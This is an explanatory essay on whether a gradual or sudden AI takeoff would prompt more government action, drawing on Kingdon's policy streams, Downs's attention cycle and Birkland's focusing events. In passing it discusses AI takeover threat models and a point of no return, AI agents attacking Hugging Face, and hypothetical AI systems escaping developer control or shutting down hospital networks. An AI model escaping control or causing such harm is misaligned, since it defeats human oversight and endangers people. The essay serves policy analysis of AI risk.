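# Focusing events, policy windows and the political response to gradual AI progress

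## What does AI takeoff speed have to do with politics?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems of modest ability to systems whose abilities far exceed those of any person. Researchers who study the risks of that transition have argued since the 2000s about how fast it will go. Its speed is a separate question from its timing, since it could start late and finish within a week, or start early and take ten years. Speed matters to engineers because it determines how many chances they get to test and repair their systems. It also matters to governments, which have to notice a danger, agree on a response, pass it into law and enforce it. Many political scientists hold that sudden disasters move governments to act more readily than problems that worsen slowly. If that is true of AI, a slow transition, which writers on AI risk usually regard as safer, could give governments more time to respond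 but put less pressure on them to do so.

In a gradual takeoff, AI develops through years of visible intermediate systems before it far exceeds human ability. In a sudden takeoff, AI goes from modest to far beyond human ability in days to months, with few visible intermediate systems. The danger in either case comes mostly from a failure of alignment, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations they never tested. Nobody has solved this problem. Luisa Rodriguez said in her introduction to a September 2025 interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that no one knows how to specify what values such systems will have.

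### Duration, smoothness and striking events

Most writers on takeoff describe it as "slow" or "fast", but they disagree on what the words mean. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time between roughly human-level AI and AI vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He called the transition slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists both this definition and an economic one from *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, which the world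 economy has never come near. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore slow only compared with a much faster one, and might well count as moderate by Bostrom's definition.

People may call a takeoff gradual because it takes a long time or because it is smooth, meaning that measured progress stays close to its earlier trend. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, treats smoothness as a measure of how surprising progress is, separate from its speed. Progress can be very rapid but follow a predictable curve, or be slow but come in unexpected jumps.

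Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His model assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, which rules out sudden leaps. The median answer was about three years, less than one term of a US president. A tenth of the simulated runs took under ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years. The inputs are very uncertain, but the estimates show that assuming continuous progress does little to narrow down how long the transition would take. Astral Codex Ten's review of the report, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe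 even faster takeoff* suggests that the smooth path is probably quicker on average, because each generation of AI along it is already helping to produce the next.

Politicians, though, respond to events, such as a widely discussed product launch, an accident or an attack, rather than to how long takeoff lasts or how smooth it is. Neither the length nor the smoothness of takeoff determines how many striking events occur. A capability score might rise by the same amount every quarter while the public sees nothing for two years, and then an AI system shuts down a hospital network. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to argue that a process can be continuous underneath and still take the public by surprise. Arguments about the politics of takeoff often assume, without saying so, that smooth progress will be uneventful, and they rely heavily on that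 assumption.

### Why gradual takeoff looks safer

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff because he thought that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, and that a cruder AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any intellectual job) would have almost as large an effect on the world. If he is right about both, somebody will build and use the cruder system first, and AI will have transformed the economy before anyone has the finished system. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

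He thought the strongest counterargument was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, who differ modestly in biology but enormously in power. If early AGI were like the chimp, it would be nearly useless, and takeoff would be sudden. He answered that evolution never selected chimps for anything like the ability to do science, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every step. He replied similarly to the idea that AI progress will explode through self-improvement, arguing that a cruder system will already have been improving itself more slowly.

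This argument is about which path is more likely, but Christiano also drew a strategic lesson from it. People would make decisions about AGI in a world where "everything is already going crazy", not one that looked like 2018 except that a single project was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Other writers supplied the further steps needed to argue that such a world would be safer.

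Bostrom expected that a transition lasting decades would give governments and other institutions time to react, and let developers test slightly stronger systems one after another. CeSIA's chapter puts more weight on failures that people can see and repair. When users find a way to "jailbreak" a language model, or talk it out of its safety rules, the developer can patch the next version. This cycle continues as models get stronger if progress is gradual, but if it is sudden, the developer may have to close every such hole before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify before a fix is ready. Regulators could, at least in principle, follow the same cycle by holding an inquiry after an incident, making a rule based on what they find, and using the next incident to see where the rule fell short.

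How much time a gradual takeoff really gives depends on where one stops counting. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the date to watch is the point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. It may come years before any AI system holds power. One of his examples is itself a gradual takeoff. Weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy, capabilities improve much faster than alignment techniques, and so much money is being made that political opposition defeats every proposal to slow down. Nothing has seized control of anything at that stage, and it is already too late. (Kokotajlo allows that the loss of influence could stretch over several years, so that "point" is a simplification.)

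The politically useful part of a takeoff runs from the first evidence that convinces officials to the point of no return. A government can respond in time only if this period is longer than it needs to agree on a measure and put it into force. A ten-year takeoff is politically short if the first convincing evidence comes in the ninth year, because that leaves at most two years to act.

### The political objection

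Someone can grant the whole technical case above and still doubt that gradual takeoff is much safer. The doubt is about governments, and it goes like this:

1. Governments make major policy mainly after shocks.
2. Smooth growth in AI capabilities produces few shocks.
3. So the extra time of a gradual takeoff goes largely unused.
4. A sudden takeoff would shock governments into acting.

The conclusion is that a gradual takeoff would draw less government action than a sudden one, and would lose some of its safety advantage. Premise 3 is meant to follow from premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 is a separate claim that the comparison depends on. If it is false, governments may still waste the extra years a gradual takeoff gives them, but it hasn't been shown that they would do better in a sudden one.

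Each premise has a possible weak point, which in premise 1 is the word "mainly". Even if nine in ten major safety laws came after a disaster, it could be that only one disaster in twenty led to a law, since there are many disasters and few major laws. Premise 1 is about the share of laws that follow shocks, but premise 4 depends on the share of shocks that produce laws, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. Policy may also change without a disaster. *Warning shots*, an essay written after AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, is named after the AI-risk community's term for an AI failure serious enough to reveal the danger but small enough to survive. The essay describes more than fifteen years of watching concern about AI spread, very fast since the start of 2026, and predicts that job losses or lesser incidents could create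 the political will that others hope to get from a catastrophe. This is one person's impression, and it is about concern, not legislation.

Premise 2 links a curve to the events people experience. One reason to believe it is habituation. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists suddenness among the conditions for an effective warning and calls the alternative "frog boiling", in which a society fails to notice a change because it is gradual. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes something similar among AI researchers. Alarming behaviours first appeared in weak, incoherent systems that threatened nobody, and people who saw them there learned not to worry. One reason to doubt the premise is exposure. A gradual takeoff gives more people access to more systems for more years, and if serious accidents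 happen at a roughly steady rate, the longer path will have more of them. The premise simply assumes that a string of moderate accidents doesn't have the same effect as one large shock, which is an open question.

Premise 3 is weakest where it assumes that time is wasted unless a shocked government uses it. Developers can patch their models, researchers can study the intermediate systems, and campaigners can draft bills to have ready. Extra time can also do harm, as in Kokotajlo's example, where each profitable year adds to the opposition. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, that give a rough idea of the stakes. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries about as hard as it does today, with perhaps ten people in each company working to put safety measures in place. He put it at about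 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement that included a slowdown. These were tentative personal judgements, and he has since revised the size of the reduction downward. But any estimates of this kind imply that a few extra years are worth much less without political will.

Premise 4 could fail because the warning comes too late or because the response to it is poor. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* requires a warning to come while effective prevention is still possible. A takeoff that lasts days and happens inside one company's data centres might give officials nothing to react to until it is over, when the shock would come too late to help. Even a large, clear and early warning might not help much. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says humanity could well respond "minimally, unseriously, or in a way that ends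 up backfiring disastrously". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act now, which gives them a reason to play down the value of waiting for a shock, but that does not make them wrong.

### Attention, agenda, adoption and adequate policy

Much of the disagreement over these premises comes from what people mean by "act". After an AI incident, newspapers may run the story for a week and polls may show that the public is worried. This attention goes with high salience, which means that the problem stands out strongly to the public and to officials. But the problem may still not be on the agenda, the short list of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. A minister can express concern and then return to other work. A problem can also stay on the agenda for years, through hearings, inquiries and draft bills, without adoption, which is the passing of a binding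 law, rule or treaty. A voluntary pledge by companies is not adoption, even if heads of government attend the signing.

A policy can be adopted and still be inadequate. A legislature may pass a law against the kind of AI failure that was in the news but not the more dangerous kind, or assign enforcement to an agency with no staff. Policy is adequate only if it addresses the actual hazard, somebody enforces it, and it takes effect before the point of no return.

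Evidence gets harder to find at each step in this sequence. Researchers can count articles and poll answers within days of an event, and hearings within months. Laws may take years, and by then so much else has happened that it is hard to attribute them to any single event. Judging whether a policy is adequate requires estimating what would have happened without it, and nobody can check that estimate for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

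So it matters which of these a finding is about. Premise 1 is about adoption, so the growing concern that *Warning shots* describes does not refute it, because concern is a form of attention. Premise 4 counts in favour of a sudden takeoff only if it is about adequate policy. Governments that rushed through a law aimed at the wrong danger would have acted, but the takeoff would be as dangerous as before.

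## How does a problem reach a government's agenda?

Officials hear about many more problems than they have time to deal with, so most never reach the agenda, however serious they are. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain which ones do. His account, known as the multiple streams framework, remains one of the main theories in the field.

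Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model. As Signé recounts in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Brookings Institution, May 2026), Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen argued in 1972 that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding arise separately in organisations and combine in ways that are hard to predict. In their model, organisations don't move in order from a problem to a list of options to a choice, and a solution may be years older than the problem it ends up attached to. Kingdon kept this idea but found more of a pattern in it.

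### The three streams

Kingdon described three streams of activity that run continuously in a political system. In the problem stream, people argue about what is wrong and whether the government should fix it. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

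Kingdon distinguished a condition, which people live with, from a problem, which they expect somebody to do something about. According to SuperSummary, a study guide to his book, whether people see a condition as a problem depends on their values, on comparisons with other countries or groups, and on how they categorize the condition. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, for example, officials might treat it as a product defect, a mental-health matter or a question of free speech, each of which belongs to a different department. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, uses the word "ambiguity" when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. More evidence doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity, because two officials can agree on what a new AI model can do and still disagree about whether it is a military advantage or a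 hazard.

Officials come to notice conditions in three ways:

- **Indicators** are regularly measured quantities, such as a death rate or a capability score. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a chapter in a college textbook, gives the example of opioid deaths in the United States, which doctors began to report in growing numbers in the early 2000s. Officials ignore many such changes, and it often takes an interest group or an agency to make something of the figures.
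- **Focusing events**, in Kingdon's loose sense, are crises, disasters and powerful symbols. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to sudden, rare, harmful events that officials and the public learn of together.
- **Feedback** is what officials learn from programmes they already run, through audits, complaints and casework. A country with no AI regulator gets little of it about AI.

Proposals develop separately from the recognition of problems, in the policy stream. Ideas circulate there among specialists for years, and most are eventually dropped. Those that last tend to be technically workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who have to approve them. Whether anyone in power wants them depends on the politics stream, where a change of government can suddenly make a hopeless proposal attractive.

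Signé gives invented cases in which only one stream is ready. In one, a city has good data and local press coverage on a surge in pedestrian deaths, but nobody has drafted a plan and no council member has taken up the cause. In another, researchers have a cheap school screening test for mental illness that worked in three districts, but stigma keeps people from seeing mental illness as the government's business. In a third, a new governor is eager to spend money on rural broadband but has little idea which places lack it. The framework predicts that all three efforts will stall unless somebody supplies what is missing.

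### How a policy window opens and closes

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, making major change possible. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarises what Kingdon thought could open one: a new problem, a new definition of an old problem, a change of administration or parliament, or a change in the national mood. Disasters are therefore only one way for a window to open, and some of the others are predictable because elections are scheduled. The claim that governments make major policy *mainly* after shocks goes further than Kingdon's theory and needs separate evidence.

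A policy window has no effect unless someone uses it. Kingdon calls the people who use these windows policy entrepreneurs. They prepare a proposal in advance and push it when a window opens. A policy analyst Kingdon interviewed compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who will miss it if they aren't ready to paddle (quoted in Crossley, 2022, *The opening of a policy window*).

Suppose that a campaign group has drafted a bill requiring companies to report serious AI accidents. For two years no legislator is interested. Then an AI system shuts down a hospital network. Within days the group is presenting its bill as the answer to the hospital failure, and it finds a committee chair who wants to be seen responding. Political scientists call this step coupling, because the entrepreneur joins a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity that had existed separately. If the group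 had begun drafting on the day of the accident, it would probably have been too late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so solutions may need to exist before the attention arrives. (The example also shows a weakness of policy made this way. The group wrote its bill before the accident, and the bill may do nothing about the fault that closed the hospitals.)

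A policy window can close because the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or supporters of action can't agree on a single proposal. People may also give up because they decide nothing is going to happen. After an AI accident, an inquiry or a voluntary promise from the company might be enough to close the window by making the problem *seem* fixed, even if it hasn't been. Cairney and Zahariadis say that many windows open and most close before anyone can use them. If so, the number of windows that AI incidents open is a poor guide to the number of laws that will follow.

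### Why attention fades while the problem remains

The economist Anthony Downs had already described how public attention runs out. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's perception of most domestic crises in the United States reflects a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom more than it reflects changes in real conditions. The cycle has five stages:

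1. Before the public notices, the condition is bad and some experts are already alarmed.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, alarms the public, which is also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. Part of the cost is money, but part of it is that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. Cars cause smog and congestion, and their owners like having them.
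4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are simply bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. The problem goes into a long limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

On this account, attention fades because people learn that fixing the problem would be painful, and a second wave of publicity won't remove that obstacle.

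Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to harm a minority directly, to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack lasting excitement. AI's current harms fit the first two conditions fairly well, since most users have not been seriously hurt by AI and many find it useful. The third is less clear, because AI keeps producing new things to talk about. The cycle is also more dangerous for AI than for Downs's examples. He thought that conditions such as poverty and malnutrition were usually far worse before the public noticed them than afterwards. In a gradual takeoff, AI systems become more capable every year, so the public could lose interest in AI risk while the risk was still growing.

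The agencies and programmes that governments create while interest is high usually survive into the fifth stage, after the public has moved on. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which outlived public interest in the War on Poverty. He expected problems that had been through the cycle to receive more attention on average than problems the public had not yet discovered.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this on 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, counting each time the government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak decade, either during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In five areas where they compared the years before and after the peak decade, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards.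 That figure is rough, because for defence and international affairs "before" means only 1933 to 1939, and their own table seems to put the peak for education in the last decade of the data, leaving no later years to compare. Reorganising an agency also doesn't necessarily change what it does. Still, their data give some support to the idea that a burst of attention can have lasting effects if it lasts long enough for the government to set something up.

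### An early test on AI: US federal documents, 2016–2020

Kingdon's framework has seldom been applied to technology. One exception is *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), which uses it to study how the US government wrote about AI in the years before ChatGPT. Schiff read 63 of the 66 strategic documents that the government had collected on its AI.gov website, about 2,300 pages in all, and labelled each relevant paragraph with the events, indicators, problems and solutions it mentioned. He sorted most of these labels into "traditional" ones, about economic growth, technical progress and competition between countries, and "transformative" ones, about social and ethical concerns.

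Nearly 96% of the focusing events in the documents were traditional, as were 84% of the indicators. Only 10 documents mentioned a transformative event, such as a scandal, a disaster or a protest, while 40 mentioned a traditional one. By then the press had reported wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but the documents mentioned very little of this.

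The 96% figure should be interpreted with care. Schiff defined focusing events broadly, including companies adopting AI and computers doing well at games. Few of these were sudden or harmful, so most would not meet Birkland's definition. He also classed expert warnings as traditional, although he found that the well-known ones, from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, rarely appeared. One person did all the labelling. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, where officials may be less inclined than legislators to cite a scandal, even one that has influenced them.

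Despite the lack of scandals, 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics, almost as many as discussed innovation (59). But ethics was the leading theme in only 12, while innovation led in 40, and ethics appeared more often in introductions and mission statements than in the detailed sections. Four kinds of proposal made up 53% of all the proposals: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training.

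Schiff suggests two explanations from the policy stream: some ethical proposals, such as measures against inequality, went beyond what US officials would accept, and others were not technically ready. According to a 2019 document on AI standards, there was broad agreement that ethical considerations should play a part, but it was unclear how. If Schiff is right, a serious AI accident in 2019 might have opened a policy window when very few proposals were ready to adopt.

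Signé describes a later 2024 study by Schiff that compared attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Public attention came before congressional attention when people were discussing the economics of AI, but not when they were discussing its ethics. Officials seem to respond to some public concerns about AI and ignore others, so high salience alone may not be enough to get a particular AI danger onto the agenda.

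### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism of Kingdon's framework is that it explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. Once a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some willing politicians, and conclude that a window was open. Predicting when a window will open is much harder. Signé treats this as a measurement problem and points to later work that turns the framework into testable propositions. Cairney and Zahariadis, for example, proposed that a condition is more likely to become a problem after a sudden change in an indicator, a focusing event, or feedback that links it to a past policy failure. They also proposed that a proposal does better if the governing party "owns" the issue and organised opposition is weak. This is an improvement, although analysts still have some freedom to decide afterwards what counted as a "sudden"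 change.

If indicators get attention mainly when they jump, a capability score that climbs steadily during a gradual takeoff will attract little attention, even if it ends up very high. Someone might still make smooth growth look sudden, for instance by publicising the moment when an AI system first outperforms human experts at a dangerous task.

Critics also doubt that the three streams are independent. A popular solution can make people notice the problem it solves, and specialists adjust their proposals to suit politicians long before a window opens. Large technology companies may be the clearest case. Shaleen Khanal, Hongzhou Zhang and Araz Taeihagh argued in 2025 that these companies act in all three streams by drawing attention to some AI issues over others, offering their own products as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research. They have less need to wait for a window, and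 they could presumably help to close one.

Defenders can reply that the streams only need to be partly independent, as Schiff describes them. The advice to have a proposal ready depends on problems, proposals and political opportunities arriving in no fixed order, which can be true even if each influences the others. The reply is weaker where one group of companies influences all three.

Kingdon's account also stops once an issue reaches the agenda, and many issues go no further. Signé reports that Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer addressed this in 2015 by splitting the policy window in two. In the agenda window, a problem is paired with a proposal. In the decision window, politicians try to get the proposal adopted, and their success depends on who has a veto and how many votes each party has. Camilla Bakken Øvald added in 2024 that the agenda window often produces only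 a commitment to do something, with the content still open to bargaining. An AI accident could easily open the agenda window without changing the number of votes available in the decision window.

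## What is a focusing event, and how often does one change policy?

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to include symbols and officials' personal experiences as well as disasters. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of how new machines were raising the cost of medical care. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues that this definition is too broad because symbols and personal experiences don't happen at a definite time and place, and people in politics promote symbols constantly. Since a disaster has a date and a location, researchers can compare what officials discussed before and after it.

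Birkland had proposed a narrower definition in 1997, which Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, quotes in full. It has five criteria:

1. The event is sudden. It need not be unforeseeable. Californians know that a large earthquake will come, but not when or exactly where.
2. It is relatively uncommon. Birkland suspects that events of one kind stop focusing attention if they become frequent.
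3. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible. An accident that hurts nobody can therefore qualify. So could an AI system that escapes its developer's control for an hour and does no damage.
4. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or "community of interest", meaning a group of people with something in common. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place, while road deaths are scattered. Aviation has more focusing events for that reason.
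5. Officials and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. This makes it hard for anyone to keep the matter among specialists. If an AI company discovered a dangerous failure, told a regulator in private and published an account a year later, the failure would not meet this criterion.

An event that meets all five is still only a *potential* focusing event, because nobody knows in advance how much attention it will get. Birkland generally looked for effects in the two years after an event. The word "potential" keeps the theory testable, because if researchers called an event "focusing" only once it had drawn attention, focusing events would draw attention by definition.

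### Why some disasters change more than others

Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He measured how much the agenda grew around each event and examined possible explanations for the growth: the deaths and damage, the number of people the event might affect, the amount of news coverage, how many groups spoke up, and what they said about existing policy. He also studied who testified before congressional committees and what they talked about. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, reported that most of the events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, but that the effects varied greatly with the type of event and the people who worked on the issue.

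Earthquakes and hurricanes are the most useful comparison because both destroy buildings and kill people. In 1977 Congress set up a national programme to reduce earthquake damage, but it had no equivalent for windstorms until 2004. Witnesses who testified about hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief. Witnesses on earthquakes also talked about relief when discussing a specific earthquake, but otherwise they talked mainly about the national programme, a policy they could discuss even without a recent disaster.

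In the lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) attributes much of this difference to organised expertise. Seismologists founded a professional society in 1906, the year of the great San Francisco earthquake, and structural engineering became a strong discipline from the 1930s onwards. By the 1970s these groups had allies in government, including President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press. So when an earthquake came, the experts and their allies knew what they wanted Congress or California to do about it. The professional community concerned with hurricanes was small and had little presence in Washington before 2004.

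The comparison can't show that organisation was decisive, because Birkland lists other differences between earthquakes and hurricanes. Earthquakes come without warning, which causes more dread. Several large ones struck a single state, so the same officials had to deal with them repeatedly. Engineers can do much to protect buildings against shaking, whereas protection against hurricanes depends more on unpopular limits on land use. Hurricane Andrew, which devastated part of Florida in 1992, is also a partial exception. The state changed its building code and created a catastrophe fund although there were still few hurricane specialists, so a large enough disaster may make up for some lack of preparation.

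The political response to oil spills and nuclear accidents depended heavily on what people could see. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, television showed oil-covered birds and sea mammals in what viewers thought of as untouched wilderness. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less often and spoke about spills in general. Congress then passed oil-spill clean-up legislation that had been stalled for fourteen years.

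The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 partly melted a reactor's fuel, but it did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss it in Congress than oil companies were to discuss the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Its representatives argued that the accident was a success because the backup safety systems had worked. People in the field had taken sides years earlier, and the accident had less concrete results than the spill. An AI near miss could easily lead to a similar dispute, with critics citing the failure and the company citing the safeguard that stopped it.

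People can credit a dramatic event with a change that was already under way. Many believe that the Three Mile Island accident ended the building of nuclear plants in the United States, but Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that civilian nuclear power was effectively no longer an option by 1974, five years before the accident.

These comparisons help explain how a disaster affects policy, but they are less useful for estimating how often one does. Researchers tend to study fields where disasters are known to matter, and Birkland admits that this may amount to choosing cases by their outcome. A better estimate has to start from a list of events compiled without regard to what governments did next.

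### How many events reach the agenda?

Alexandrova used such a list to study attention in the European Council, the regular summit of the European Union's heads of state and government. She compared the written conclusions the Council published after its meetings from 1975 to 2012 with 4,725 potential focusing events outside the EU. These were 3,615 disasters that killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000; 184 terrorist attacks that killed or injured at least 100 people; and 926 entries for armed conflicts, counted by year.

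Only 97 of the 4,725 events, or 2.1%, appeared in the conclusions. The share was 7.2% for violent acts and 0.5% for disasters. In January 2010 an earthquake in Haiti killed more than 200,000 people. EU foreign ministers held an extraordinary meeting about it, but the heads of government did not discuss it at their next summit, which was about the Greek debt crisis.

More than half of all summits discussed at least one crisis, and events abroad accounted for about 9% of the text of the conclusions. A prime minister who attended for a decade could accurately say that shocks regularly disrupted the agenda, even though almost no potential shocks reached it.

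Events were more likely to reach the agenda if they killed more people or happened nearby. Alexandrova's figures imply that about 11% of events in neighbouring countries reached the agenda, against just over 1% of events elsewhere. Events were less likely to reach it in years with many other events, or if they happened in countries that had them often. An AI accident would have to compete for attention with any wars and financial crises happening at the same time.

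The 2.1% figure does not apply directly to AI. Heads of government take up few issues, and the sample includes events the EU cannot prevent by legislating, such as earthquakes in Haiti. A serious AI accident within the EU would presumably be much more likely to reach their agenda. It's also unclear which of her categories AI belongs in, because she grouped industrial accidents with natural disasters. And even an expression of sympathy in the conclusions counted as reaching the agenda.

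### Do disasters change policy?

A place on the agenda is not enough to get a policy adopted. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, the news media and Congress discussed many causes, including guns, video games, lax parenting and shortages of money for school programmes. Federal legislation covered only harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security and violence prevention. Congress had the power and the votes for these measures, but it has little control over how schools are run, the constitution limits what it can do about video games, and the gun lobby could block gun control.

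Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test of whether disasters improve policy, in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster*. They used government reports made under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 UN agreement on reducing the risk from natural hazards. Each government scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers calculated how much the average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in 85 countries, and checked whether it changed more in countries that had suffered more disasters, or worse ones, in the earlier period.

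"Worse" meant worse than usual for that country. The test used four measures (the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses), each divided by the country's own long-term average. This was sensible because a flood that would be routine in Bangladesh might be a national trauma elsewhere, and according to the theory, exceptional events are the ones that change policy.

They found almost no relationship, with harder-hit countries improving a little less. The result held for different types of hazard, for rich and poor countries, and for long-term averages over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their 30-year averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase. Japan's did not change, even though its losses included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. The largest increase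 was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

Meanwhile, 63 of the 85 countries reported better policies in the later period. Governments were evidently improving their policies for reasons other than recent disasters, perhaps including the UN framework itself. This counts against the idea that policy changes only after a disaster. But the average gain was only about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale, which is steady administrative progress rather than the "major policy" of premise 1.

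The data have other weaknesses. Officials scored their own work, although they had little to gain from inflating the scores, since no money depended on them. An average over 22 activities can also hide a large change in one area. For example, Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012, which might barely affect such an average. And the disaster database includes events that killed as few as ten people, so the test mostly covers ordinary disasters and tells us less about the rare ones that dominate a country's politics for years.

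A newer study looked at actions instead of self-assigned marks. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019, such as flood defences and evacuation plans, with 673 disasters in the surrounding regions over the preceding five years. About 47% of the measures were aimed at a type of disaster that had recently struck. But the number and severity of disasters were weak predictors of how many measures a city took. Larger cities, and cities in politically stable countries, took more measures regardless of which disasters had struck.

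Economic losses were the main exception. Cities took more measures against a type of disaster when it had caused greater losses in countries that were politically stable or that appointed officials on merit, but elsewhere losses had no detectable effect. This fits Birkland's explanation for earthquakes, in which somebody has to be able to turn the experience into policy. Cities also acted after recent disasters but not after older ones. Deaths made hardly any difference, although in Alexandrova's study they helped put events on the agenda. The two studies cover very different institutions, but they suggest that the features of a shock that attract attention may not be the ones that lead to action.

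### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The usual way to support premise 1, that governments make major policy mainly after shocks, is to take important laws and look for a disaster that came before each one. In his lecture, Birkland lists sixteen items, mostly laws and programmes, and pairs each with at least one earthquake. He pairs two California laws of 1986 with the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, and the national programme of 1977 with several earthquakes, including one in Alaska thirteen years earlier. If the search can go that far back and include other countries, almost any law could be paired with an earthquake.

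Even a stricter list would measure only P(shock | reform), the probability of a shock given a reform. Premise 4 depends on P(reform | shock), the probability of a reform given a shock, which can be very different.

Suppose researchers follow 20 countries for 50 years, or 1,000 country-years, and these countries pass ten major AI safety laws in that time. Nine of the laws come in the year after a serious accident. The table shows what this would mean if accidents were rare and if they were common.

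| | Accidents rare | Accidents common |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years just after an accident | 200 | 900 |
| Other country-years | 800 | 100 |
| Laws passed just after an accident | 9 | 9 |
| Laws passed in other years | 1 | 1 |
| Share of laws that follow an accident | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a law in a year just after an accident | 4.5% | 1% |
| Chance of a law in any other year | 0.125% | 1% |

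If accidents are rare, a law is 36 times as likely in the year after one as in any other year, though more than 95% of the years after an accident still pass without a law. If accidents are common, they have no effect, and nine in ten laws follow an accident only because nine in ten years do. A historian who looked only at the ten laws would find the same 90% in both cases and might well conclude that accidents drive legislation.

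Testing whether shocks matter requires comparing the last two rows, which takes data on the years when nothing happened as well as on the laws. Even then, something else might explain the difference. For example, countries that use more AI could have both more accidents and more officials who understand it. The Nohrstedt studies come closest to this comparison, since they include places that had few disasters or mild ones, and they find little difference.

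Premise 1 roughly describes some fields. In earthquake safety and oil-spill regulation, disasters came before major laws, and some of those laws would probably have come much later without them. But no study described here took a representative sample of major laws and counted how many followed a shock, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the premise's "mainly" is right. The closest figure is for government attention rather than laws. A 2012 study by van Assche, which Alexandrova cites, linked about 40% of the large jumps in the Belgian government's agenda to focusing events.

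The evidence contradicts the stronger reading of premise 1, that a shock will usually bring about major policy. Most potential focusing events do not reach the top of the agenda, and countries that suffer more or worse disasters do not generally improve their policies faster. Birkland now argues that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create new policies by themselves.

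A sudden AI takeoff could be a much larger shock than an ordinary flood, and the large-sample tests may not predict the political response to it because they contain very few shocks as large as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks led to the USA Patriot Act within weeks and a new government department the following year, before the commission investigating them had reported. But the political right had wanted most of the Act's provisions for years, so even then the speed of the response depended on proposals that existed before the attacks.

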